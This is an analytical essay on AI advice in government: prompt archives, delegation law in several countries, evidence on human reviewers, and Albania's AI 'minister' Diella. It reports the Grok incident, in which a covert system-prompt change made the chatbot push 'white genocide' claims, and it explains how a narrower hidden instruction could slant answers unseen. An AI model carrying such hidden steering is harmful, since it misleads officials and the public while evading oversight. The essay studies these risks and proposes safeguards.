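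On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It said the change had bypassed its normal review, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

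That account comes from the company, which had good reason to blame an individual. But it establishes that one person with the right access could alter the political content of a widely used chatbot overnight. Users noticed because the instruction worked so badly. If the same person had limited the instruction to questions about South African land law, an adviser at a foreign ministry might have read the result as an ordinary answer and put it in a briefing. The adviser's transcript would have shown an innocent question and a plausible reply, but not the instruction that shaped the reply.

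Different parties can therefore steer different layers of the system. In Lee's case, the president chose the question and Google controlled most of the rest. A ministry that runs its own tool has more control over the prompt and the documents, so it can more easily adapt the tool to its work, but also more easily get the answer it wants.

### Prompt archives and registers

A prompt archive would keep what officials ask the AI system and what it produces. Britain has part of the legal basis for one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information there, treats both the prompts staff enter for work and the resulting text as subject to the law. Its guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, tells public authorities to search any tool that keeps past conversations when a request covers them, and to move official material into their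 normal records system. A department can't refuse to release an AI answer just because it is wrong.

A right to see records of officials' conversations with an AI system does little if a department can choose software that doesn't create them, so a rule for archives has to require the software to log conversations. Thousands of British civil servants have used Redbox, the government's own chatbot. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) relays a New Scientist report that departments said they kept no record of the prompts. Jon Baines, the firm's data protection specialist, found that surprising.

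A useful record also has to cover more than the conversation. For the Westhaven closure, it would include the date, the exact model version, the system prompt, the attached documents and every attempt at the question. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), an interview about the Lee dispute, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson describes doing a small version of this when she showed an AI-generated picture in a talk, with the prompt and the name of the software on the same slide. The picture was harmless, but she wanted to model good practice for leaders. She also warns that when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe its answer came from there. People can still check whether the source supports the answer, as they could with Lee's articles of law.

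Publishing system prompts also helps, within limits. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025. Readers found a line in them that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and xAI deleted it. The company later blamed an update to separate code that had fed Grok additional instructions. A published prompt may therefore omit some of the model's instructions, and outsiders can't tell whether it does without access to the running system.

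The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and British central departments must publish register entries for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. An entry typically explains what a tool is for, who owns it and how staff use it. Registers suit routine uses of AI, since Westhaven's residents could learn from one that a system ranks hospitals for closure. But an entry describes a tool in general, so it would not mention that the minister asked a chatbot about Westhaven on the train home. It also goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model, unless somebody has a duty to update it.

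An archive or register can't show by itself that advice changed a decision, because people also need to know what the minister thought beforehand. This is why Lee's remarks of 13 October are useful. If Westhaven's minister had publicly promised on Monday to keep the hospital open, asked the system on Tuesday and announced the closure on Wednesday, residents would have good reason to suspect that the system's advice changed the decision, though a call from the finance ministry on Tuesday could also have been the cause.

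### Asking the question again

Outsiders can also test an answer without anyone's permission by repeating the question. Na Kyung-won and the Chosun Ilbo did this informally, but a proper test would change one thing at a time.

A newspaper could put Lee's question to the same version of Gemini 100 times from new accounts and count how many answers find the attendance lawful, ignoring differences in wording. This would show how much the conclusion varies by chance. The newspaper could then ask 100 times with an opening sentence that calls the critics unreasonable, and 100 times with one that praises the old custom. Suppose 95 of the first 100 answers find the attendance lawful. If about 95 in each of the other batches do too, the legal conclusion doesn't depend much on the framing. If only 40 do when the question praises the custom, Na's complaint about biased questions looks much stronger,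 and nobody should rest a constitutional argument on a single reply.

This test would cost a newspaper very little, and an archive of the leader's exact words would make it more accurate. But the supplier may have replaced the model before the testers begin. Testers also can't reach a ministry's internal tool or reproduce the notes that a chatbot has stored about a president. And the test detects only answers that vary, so it would miss a slant from training, which would appear in all 300 replies and look like reliability.

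Comparing models from different suppliers helps show whether a supplier is influencing the answers. When an answer isn't easy to find, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, just as she would ask several people with different academic backgrounds. If Gemini, a Chinese model and a French model all give the same interpretation of Article 12(4), Google's influence is an unlikely explanation. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because suppliers train their models on much of the same text, so all three could repeat the same mistake.

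### Does disclosure drive use underground?

Lee was mocked nationwide after he published his exchange, while Trump refused to answer and press attention moved elsewhere. A politician comparing the two cases might reasonably decide to keep quiet, and there are signs that some British officials reached the same conclusion. *The net widens* (Savage, 2025) reports ministers' frustration at the Kyle release and recalls Tony Blair's regret at having introduced freedom of information law, which he thought risked stopping frank discussion. PRII's *AI Transparency* (2025), a second-hand summary of the same newspaper's coverage, adds that officials across government were reconsidering their recent chatbot use.

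Later requests often failed. DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025) shows that a request for all ministers' chatbot records was refused. In reply to another request, DSIT said that Kyle's fellow ministers in the department had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The New Scientist reporter asked for internal messages about his story, and the department rejected the request as vexatious. He found that the government had become "much cagier" about freedom of information, especially on AI.

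This evidence shows that officials became more reluctant to release records, but we can't tell whether they moved their questions to private phones, because nobody counted how often they used chatbots before and after. They may have stopped asking silly questions, or stopped asking altogether. The country would be worse off if a minister who was embarrassed to ask a civil servant what a basic term means didn't ask a chatbot either.

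A minister's AI conversations are harder to obtain if they took place on a private phone. The ICO's guidance covers whatever staff at a public authority generate with AI for work, and it doesn't distinguish between government and personal devices. But johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* says Kyle's prompts were released because he used a government device, which suggests that prompts on a minister's own phone might be exempt. Even if the law does cover them, someone has to decide which conversations count as official, and the minister is usually the only person who knows they took place.

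A workable rule would probably depend on how the AI was used. When a leader cites an AI answer in public, or officials put one in the file for a formal decision, the government should publish the full record with the decision. Exploratory questions could go into an archive that opens after a delay, with exceptions for security. This rule would leave ministers room to think, and it would have required Lee to publish his exact question and any earlier attempts along with the answer he chose. Officials would also have less reason to use their own phones if the government's tool were as good as the commercial ones.

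None of this would catch a minister who asks a chatbot at home and presents the answer as her own view. Governments have always had the same problem with advice from spouses, donors and old friends. But millions of people may be consulting the same few AI systems, so a slant in one supplier's model could reach several ministers at once, each of whom believes she has had a private second opinion.

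## May elected officials hand a decision to an AI if a person signs it?

The health minister signs the notice that closes Westhaven's hospital, whoever or whatever advised her, so voters and courts have a named official to hold accountable. Her signature may also make the arrangement lawful, because the government can argue that it has delegated nothing if a person gives the final approval. Courts in the United States, Germany and Britain would probably treat that argument differently. Studies of how well people check advice before approving it give little reason to trust a signature on its own.

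### The United States: an agency's say-so

The US Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power, but Congress can't write every rule itself. Courts let it leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning that Congress has made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the leading recent case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*.

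A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits what the government can hand to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two disputes about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours for the whole industry, including smaller competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised law because boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

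The challengers in the US Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) relied on both rules. American telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit company projects the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews the figures and sets the percentage of those revenues that every carrier must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work.

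The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it was enough for the company's recommendations to need the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that the FCC could be paying attention even if it rarely changed them. The company might discuss its figures with the FCC before submitting them, or its task might be so narrow that it left little to dispute.

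If Westhaven were in the United States, this reasoning would help the official who signed the closures. Consultation is clearly lawful. Routine adoption would probably survive a constitutional challenge, since the Court declined to count approvals, and forty approvals out of forty is only an extreme case of approving freely. But the FCC controls its company closely. It appoints the board and approves the budget, and its rules forbid the company to make policy and require it to ask when a rule is unclear. A health department that rents a commercial language model has no such control over the supplier, and the model will usually answer an unclear question without referring it to anyone.

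Delegated decisions are harder to defend, as a dispute about horse racing shows. A federal law lets a private corporation investigate, fine and sue racing stables. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court ruled against that arrangement on 11 June 2026. The corporation didn't need the Federal Trade Commission's approval before it acted, and its penalties took effect at once unless someone suspended them. The court thought "tail-end" review came too late. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had upheld the same law because the Commission could review penalties and write rules requiring its permission in advance. By September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in, according to the Congressional Research Service.

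If the system's closures took effect immediately and Westhaven could appeal afterwards, the Fifth Circuit's approach seems better suited, since the surgeons may have found other jobs by the time the town won. Either approach applies only if the body making the decision counts as private. The Supreme Court has treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because Congress created it, set its goals and gave the government control of its board. By analogy, a model that the department built and ran would be legally safer than one that a supplier could change overnight.

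A legal duty to follow the list would raise the most difficult question. Congress could easily supply an intelligible principle, such as saving the most lives within a fixed budget. But the official would lose the power to approve, reject or change a recommendation, the power that saved the coal boards in 1940. If a supplier controlled the list, the arrangement would look much more like the 1936 law. The separate rule against private delegation may not last, however. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority in 2025 but doubted that the rule exists, because she found nothing in the Constitution's text to support it.

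### Is an algorithm more like a competitor or a thermometer?

Coglianese and Lehr make the most developed argument that American law permits delegation to machines in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They imagine a workplace safety agency that simulates how employers would respond to several possible regulations. An algorithm then picks the regulation that best meets a goal the agency set, and the agency issues it. No court had squarely considered such a case when they wrote.

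Coglianese and Lehr start from the intelligible principle. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Courts have accepted statutes that told agencies only to act in the "public interest", so they reason that a precise and measurable goal must be acceptable too.

They then argue that the coal producers had interests of their own, whereas an algorithm is designed to meet whatever goal officials specify. Officials can also reject its choice, alter it or switch it off, and as long as someone must sign the rule, people "retain ultimate control". They also compare algorithms to measuring instruments. They note that a court had allowed the FCC to rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences when it limited station ownership, and that food inspectors are not thought to delegate power when they use a thermometer.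 They answer the objection that a statute names "the Secretary" and not a computer by pointing out that secretaries already rely on aides whom they can overrule.

This argument is strong for software where officials list the options and define the goal. It works less well for a language model, because the supplier chose the model's training goals and no legislator approved them as hospital policy. When the ministry asks whether Westhaven should lose its hospital, the model has to weigh longer ambulance journeys against savings, possibly without instructions on how to do so. It therefore does more than a thermometer, which measures the temperature of fish but doesn't decide how cold they should be. The ministry could fix this by using the model only to estimate journey times and deaths, and deciding for itself how to weigh them against savings. The supplier's interests also matter more than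 the comparison suggests, for instance if the supplier sells software to a private hospital chain that would gain Westhaven's patients.

Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference, though they warned that this might change. The Supreme Court abandoned the practice in 2024. A department that reads "the Secretary" to include the Secretary's software must now persuade a judge that this is the best reading.

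Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, object on broader grounds. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt to new circumstances. On their view, an agency that automates its judgment gives up the qualities that justified its power, even if it breaks no law. They would let agencies use modern technology, but only tools that strengthen the agencies' legitimacy.

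The disagreement is partly about whether an agency's own staff must have the expertise. A better algorithm adds to expertise if that means accurate results, but it could slowly destroy expertise if that means staff who understand hospitals well enough to notice a bad recommendation. Coglianese has since argued that algorithms may be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials, but he accepts that an automated state might show people less empathy.

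### Germany: parliament must settle what is essential

German law demands more of parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that the legislature must decide essential matters itself, especially those that affect basic rights, rather than leave them to the executive. In its 1978 Kalkar decision, about a fast-breeder reactor, the court treated the use of nuclear power as such a matter and held that parliament had decided it clearly enough. Article 80 of the constitution also requires a statute that allows ministers to issue regulations to define their content, purpose and scope.

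The court applied this approach to software in February 2023. Laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg let the police run automated analyses across the personal data they held. The court found both provisions unconstitutional. It accepted that the legislature could leave details to the administration, but said the statute itself had to set the essential limits on the data and methods the police could use.

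Consultation would cause few problems under this rule, provided that the German equivalent of Westhaven's minister really made the decision. Routine adoption is easier to challenge than in the United States, because the argument against it doesn't depend on who signs. After forty closures the system has in effect decided how far patients must travel in an emergency, and an opponent could argue that parliament never decided this. The government would probably reply that each closure was an ordinary application of the hospital law. The outcome would depend on how specifically that law already regulated distance.

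Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an individual decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. A fee that follows from a fixed table qualifies, but a choice between Westhaven's emergency ward and a scanner in the capital would not. If an official signed the machine's choice without thinking about it, the signature would be weak evidence that a person had made the decision.

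Parliament could try to create a legal duty instead. A statute that merely told the minister to follow the system would probably fail, because it would leave the essential choices to whoever trains and updates the system. Parliament could instead write the criteria into the statute, such as the maximum distance to an emergency ward, and let software apply them. The residents would then at least know which politicians had chosen those criteria.

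### Britain: an open mind

British ministers can act through their officials. In the 1943 *Carltona* case, an official had requisitioned a factory in wartime on behalf of the minister, and the owners objected that the minister had never considered the requisition. The Court of Appeal sided with the government because no minister could personally take every decision and ministers answer to parliament for what their officials do.

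Software may not count as an official for this purpose. A minister can question a civil servant about Westhaven and move her to another job if her answers are bad. Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt by statute. For example, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A health minister without a similar statute would take a legal risk by letting a system close hospitals on its own.

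Ministers must also not "fetter" their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance when parliament has given them a choice. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, lists the bans on fettering and undue delegation among the principles at issue in automated decisions in its *Law Commission Consultation Response* (2021). Two cases from 1970 show how courts apply these bans. In *British Oxygen*, a ministry refused investment grants for gas cylinders because its policy excluded items that cost less than £25 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, as long as the ministry would listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender*, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had let a colleague make his decision.

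Under routine adoption, the health minister's position depends on which of these cases it resembles. If she would keep the hospital open after reading a convincing report about winter traffic on the coast road, the system's list is only a policy. If she signs whatever the list contains, she has treated the system much as the housing minister treated his colleague. A record of forty approvals doesn't prove a closed mind, but whether she would ever have refused is central in Britain, unlike under the American private-delegation rule. Consultation doesn't raise this problem. Neither does a legal duty to follow the list, because parliament would have left her no discretion to fetter.

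British law also expects officials to consider what is relevant and ignore what isn't. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, says it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has done this, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. In a 2024 speech, Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, examined the related problem that judges developed these rules to supervise human officials. In September 2025 the Law Commission began a project on whether automated public decisions need new legislation. It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising them, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

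### An adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has made an AI system an advisory member of its cabinet. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, the country's prime minister announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would take on this role from January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its tasks include supporting decisions and analysing them in real time. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's page *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as a current advisory member.

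Formally, the AI is only consulted, a smaller role than that of Albania's AI minister, whose appointment led to a constitutional court ruling. But the title doesn't show how often ministers depart from the advice, so the cabinet could come to adopt it routinely without anyone noticing.

Other Emirati plans go beyond advice. The government wants to use agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors and operations within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that the cabinet has approved a list of federal services for the first phase. These are targets, and automating licence renewals is a much smaller step than automating the decision to close a hospital.

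The UAE has no competitive national elections. The rulers of its seven emirates choose the president, and an electorate that they select votes for half the members of a largely advisory assembly. Ministers don't face voters, whether or not they review the AI's recommendations carefully. The case may eventually show how a cabinet works with an AI adviser, but not whether an electorate would notice bad advice or punish the ministers who took it.

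### How well do people check?

The legal arguments for a signature rest on the assumption that the signer can catch a mistake. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, tested this assumption against earlier research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as European data protection law does. Others require that officials stay free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

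Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Part of the problem is that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as *Green* (Hindi, 2025) quotes him saying. He thinks that a reviewer who misses errors can even do harm, because the promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to buy. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

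A reviewer who catches one error in five is better than no reviewer if the ministry would use the system either way, but not if parliament agreed to the system because of the reviewer. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review that evidence. This would be slow, but it would force someone to measure how well the checks work.

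Experimental evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any experiment. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had recently made them wary of discrimination.

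These results count against the idea that officials defer more to software than to human experts. They don't show that officials notice bad advice, because someone can be equally uncritical of both. To test whether officials notice it, researchers have to knowingly give some participants wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw correct advice throughout, while the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, although all the doctors had completed training in the use of AI. The sample was small and the results may not apply to ministers, but the doctors were skilled, worked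 in their own field and had only six cases to consider.

The design of the review also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Ministries often make the same mistake of requiring more work from people who disagree with the system. An official who agrees with it about Westhaven may need one click, while one who disagrees has to write a memo and defend it to her manager. Requiring the same short explanation for both choices would remove some of the temptation to agree.

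### Why 99% agreement proves nothing

If reviewers overrule the system in 1% of cases, that rate doesn't show that they are paying attention or that the system is good. A ministry that wants to defend its reviewers may still cite it as evidence of both.

Suppose officials review 1,000 recommendations about disability benefits. Testers have planted errors in 50 of them, and the rest are correct. The officials correct ten of the errors and approve the other 990 recommendations. They have agreed with the system 99% of the time but caught only 20% of the errors. If the errors had been real, 40 people would have received a wrong decision signed by an official.

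A careful reviewer who checked 1,000 recommendations from a better system and caught all ten of its mistakes would also agree with it 99% of the time. If reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate, so many combinations of the two can produce the same override rate.

| Errors in 1,000 recommendations | Share that reviewers catch | Overrides | Agreement | Errors that get through |
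|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 99% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 99% | 40 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 99% | 190 |

Kagan was therefore right that a low override rate can have an innocent explanation. But by the same arithmetic, a government can't cite a low rate as proof of careful review. Even a high rate wouldn't prove it, because officials might be overturning good recommendations and leaving the bad ones alone.

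Planting errors separates the two numbers because the testers know how many errors there are to find. Airports already use a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners react. A ministry could slip altered files into an official's normal queue without identifying them, and stop any decision on them from reaching a citizen. It would also need to count how many correct files the official rejected, since an official who rejected every file would catch all 50 errors.

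The planted errors should resemble mistakes that the system really makes, because a misplaced decimal point is much easier to spot than a fluent recommendation that leaves out the coast road. Officials who know that a test is under way may also read more carefully that week. The ministry also needs to plant enough errors to get a useful estimate. If officials catch ten out of 50, their true detection rate probably lies between 11% and 33%, whereas if they catch one out of five, the measured rate is still 20% but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62%.

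That makes the test practical for benefits, tax and visas, where officials handle thousands of similar files. It would not work for the health minister, who signed only forty hospital closures in three years and would probably notice a fake one. The ministry could instead pick a few of her closures at random and pay analysts who haven't seen the system's answer to redo the work from the original patient records. If the analysts would have kept some of those hospitals open and nobody at the ministry had raised a doubt, the minister would struggle to explain what purpose her signature served.

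## Can a constitutional court remove an AI from a cabinet?

Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025. Opposition members of parliament asked the country's Constitutional Court to undo this. On 8 October 2026 the court refused, largely because it found that Diella was not actually a minister.

### What Diella was for

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people find and obtain official documents. The state's IT agency, AKSHI, built it with Microsoft. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Tenders have long led to corruption scandals in Albania. Rama promised that ministries would hand over their tender decisions to Diella step by step,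 until the corruption had disappeared.

The promise was that an AI system would make decisions such as who builds a road. The legal documents delegated much less. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the rest of the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the result as 16 ministries and a virtual ministry led by Diella. But the disputed passages, as JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports them, made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so Diella formally received only a title.

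Rama had taken on another minister's role before. Vox News' *The Constitutional Court and the case of Gent Cakaj* (2025), an opinionated account, reports that he put himself forward as foreign minister in 2019 after the president refused his nominee, Gent Cakaj, who then ran the ministry as acting minister. The difference from an AI's case is that a parliamentary committee could have questioned Cakaj.

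Diella's first appearance in parliament showed that its title gave it little standing there. Koha.net's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama had to give the avatar part of his speaking time, because the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. The speech included a complaint that critics had called Diella unconstitutional and that this had "hurt".

A year later, there was little evidence that the original promise had been kept. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement procedures. The headline of 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) adds that it exercises no public functions. If so, it can't lawfully award contracts. The official gazette, Fletorja Zyrtare (2026), also suggests this. It lists an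 order of 7 January 2026 in which the finance minister delegated the powers of the head of a contracting authority, the public body that runs a tender. He could only do so if he still had those powers. None of this shows how often officials simply accept what Diella produces.

In October 2025 Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each of his Socialist Party's 83 members of parliament. The assistants would follow debates, tell members what they had missed and suggest whom to rebut. This would bring AI advice into the parliament that is supposed to supervise the cabinet, though only for the governing party's members.

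In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors were investigating AKSHI's director and her deputy on suspicion of rigging tenders, and a court put both under house arrest. This doesn't prove that they rigged tenders or that anyone tampered with Diella. But Rama had presented Diella as incorruptible, and AKSHI, the agency responsible for it, had the access needed to change its instructions or data.

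### A general rule or an individual act?

The Constitutional Court can decide only the kinds of case listed in Article 131 of the constitution. The 39 members, from the opposition Democratic Party, were well over the fifth of the 140-seat parliament needed to bring a request. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving Rama a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. They also alleged breaches of the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers.

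The court considered the case without oral argument on 26 May 2026. In its short statement of 8 October, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces, the court tested the claim against three parts of Article 131. The full reasons followed on 9 November. That gap is normal, since the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Raporti vjetor 2023* gives 30 days for writing them.

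Letter "c" of Article 131 lets the court review "normative acts", which are general rules. A regulation requiring every ministry to publish its tenders is a general rule, because it applies to whoever runs a ministry. A decree appointing a particular person is an individual act. The distinction affects who may complain. Politicians can challenge a general rule before it has hurt anyone, because it might hurt many people. An individual act usually affects a particular person, and the law mostly leaves it to that person to complain.

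The court held that the passages about Diella were individual, concerning only the newly appointed prime minister, and that they did not by themselves create new powers or structures. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported the conclusion that no new ministry had been created.

Another case that arose in the same week of September 2025 shows how much depends on this classification. On 16 September, the day after the cabinet decree, parliament changed its own rules. A fifth of its members challenged the change, and the Constitutional Court of Albania ruled on it in *Decision no. 18, dated 23.02.2026* (2026). Alfa Press' *The Constitutional Court annuls the Assembly's decision to change the number* (2026) reports that the opposition members won because the majority had rushed through an increase in the number of committees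 without following the proper procedure. The court was therefore willing to rule against the majority at the opposition's request in a case about a general rule.

Individual acts can also be challenged. The government dismissed the mayor of Tirana on 25 September 2025 after five days of proceedings, without giving him the notice he needed to be heard. He brought an individual complaint, described in the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Newsletter of the Constitutional Court Decisions November December 2025* (2026), and then challenged the president's decree setting a date for the election of his successor. The judges suspended that part of the decree, according to the Albanian edition, the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Buletini periodik i Gjykates Kushtetuese per periudhen Nentor Dhjetor 2025* (2026). The court can therefore stop a presidential decree when someone it harms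 brings a challenge. But the decree in Diella's case individually affected only Rama, who had wanted it.

The court's classification fits the wording of the decrees, but it leaves open where the virtual minister came from. A decree that makes someone responsible for running an office seems to assume that the office exists or will exist. According to 24 ore's headline, the court answered that creating the platform was within the prime minister's powers. That partly decides the case itself, since the members' main complaint was that no law gave him this responsibility. The court rejected that argument in the same ruling in which it found that the members couldn't bring it.

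### Whose powers had the president taken?

Letter "ç" covers disputes between state bodies over their powers. The court interpreted this broadly, saying that the bodies involved don't have to admit to a conflict as long as one body's act can affect powers that the constitution gives to another. A case like Diella's could therefore qualify even though the president and the prime minister agreed about everything.

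The court was much stricter about who may bring such a dispute. The applicant must be a party to the conflict or directly harmed by it, and the 39 members were neither. JavaNews.al reports that they had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees had taken away. This is a question of standing, the legal right to bring a case.

The members could plausibly argue that they had lost a vote on Diella. Parliament votes on the president's decrees appointing or dismissing ministers, as its lawyer stressed in a different case, covered in ACQJ's *The Balluku Case*. If Diella was in practice a minister, though not legally one, parliament had never voted on it separately as one. But the right to that vote belongs to parliament as a whole, and Rama's party held 83 of the 140 seats.

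The restriction is sensible because if any fifth of the members could sue on parliament's behalf, a minority could reopen in court every vote it had lost. Members can still defend powers that belong to them as a group, such as the constitutional power of a quarter of them to force parliament to set up a committee of inquiry. *Vendim nr. 62, datë 01.06.2026* (Constitutional Court of Albania, 2026) records that in May 2026 the court heard a dispute over powers between parliament and 38 of its members, who applied as a group of at least a quarter of parliament.

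The restriction may leave nobody willing to sue. A prime minister can bring a dispute over powers, as Rama did in another case that winter, and a majority in parliament might be able to bring one too. When all of them support an arrangement, none of them wants to challenge it, so the court's broad definition of a dispute makes no difference.

### Too little of a minister to disqualify

Letter "e", the last route open to members, lets the court check whether holders of constitutional offices are eligible, whether they also hold a legally incompatible post, and whether they were validly elected or appointed. This covers ministers. Article 103 requires a minister to be eligible for parliament, and only adult citizens are.

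The court held that this test, which Diella would fail, didn't apply. According to the reasons Zëri quotes, the "virtual minister" is a program with no body, no legal capacity and no ability to act independently, so the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts don't cover it. Diella also lacks the features of a ministry, such as an organisation, its own assets and legal responsibility for its actions.

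The opposition and the court therefore agreed that Diella could not be a minister. The opposition thought this made the appointment void, while the court thought it meant that no appointment had taken place. The result is slightly absurd, because a court could remove a human nominee for being a year too young but can't review the eligibility of a nominee that isn't a person.

Examining Diella's eligibility would also have had a drawback, because it would have treated software as a candidate that happened to fail. A later government with enough votes might then have tried to amend the criteria so that the next system passed. The court made that harder to attempt by holding that a program is not the kind of thing that can be eligible.

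### What the court said about AI and public power

The court's statement begins with a principle broader than these three points. After noting that the question was new, the court said that the use of AI can't change the constitutional and legal order in which officials exercise public powers and answer for them. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) summarizes the court as saying that AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" those powers. The court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, which requires a public body to have a legal basis for what it does.

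The statement doesn't restrict consultation, one of the four degrees of AI direction. It rules out the arrangement that Rama first described, at least if that arrangement rests only on a decree or an announcement, because a ministry that stopped deciding its own tenders would have let a tool replace its powers. It is less clear about a legal duty to follow an AI, because a law would create that duty and a government could argue that parliament, not the AI, had changed the powers. Routine adoption is the hardest case, because the official keeps her legal powers and the statement doesn't specify how much attention she must give to using them.

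The statement didn't decide the outcome, since the members lost anyway. But it comes from Albania's highest constitutional authority, so judges there can now rely on it when someone challenges an actual decision that Diella influenced. That may help the opposition more than removing Diella's title would have.

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. According to Zëri, which relays the state news agency ATSH, they argued that the court should have annulled the passages as unconstitutional, so they must have thought that at least one route was open. One can reasonably argue that the passages were more than an individual act. An appointment fills an existing post, but these passages referred to a post that no law had established, and a post can outlast the person responsible for it. The majority's answer that no post came into being is legally convincing, but it is less convincing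 politically because Rama went on presenting Diella to the world as a minister.

### A minister the courts could suspend

In November 2025 Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime suspended a human minister, Belinda Balluku, during an investigation into road-building tenders. Balluku was deputy prime minister and minister of infrastructure and energy. Rama took the suspension to the Constitutional Court of Albania as a dispute over powers, with the president and parliament as interested parties. The case ended with the court's *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026* (2026).

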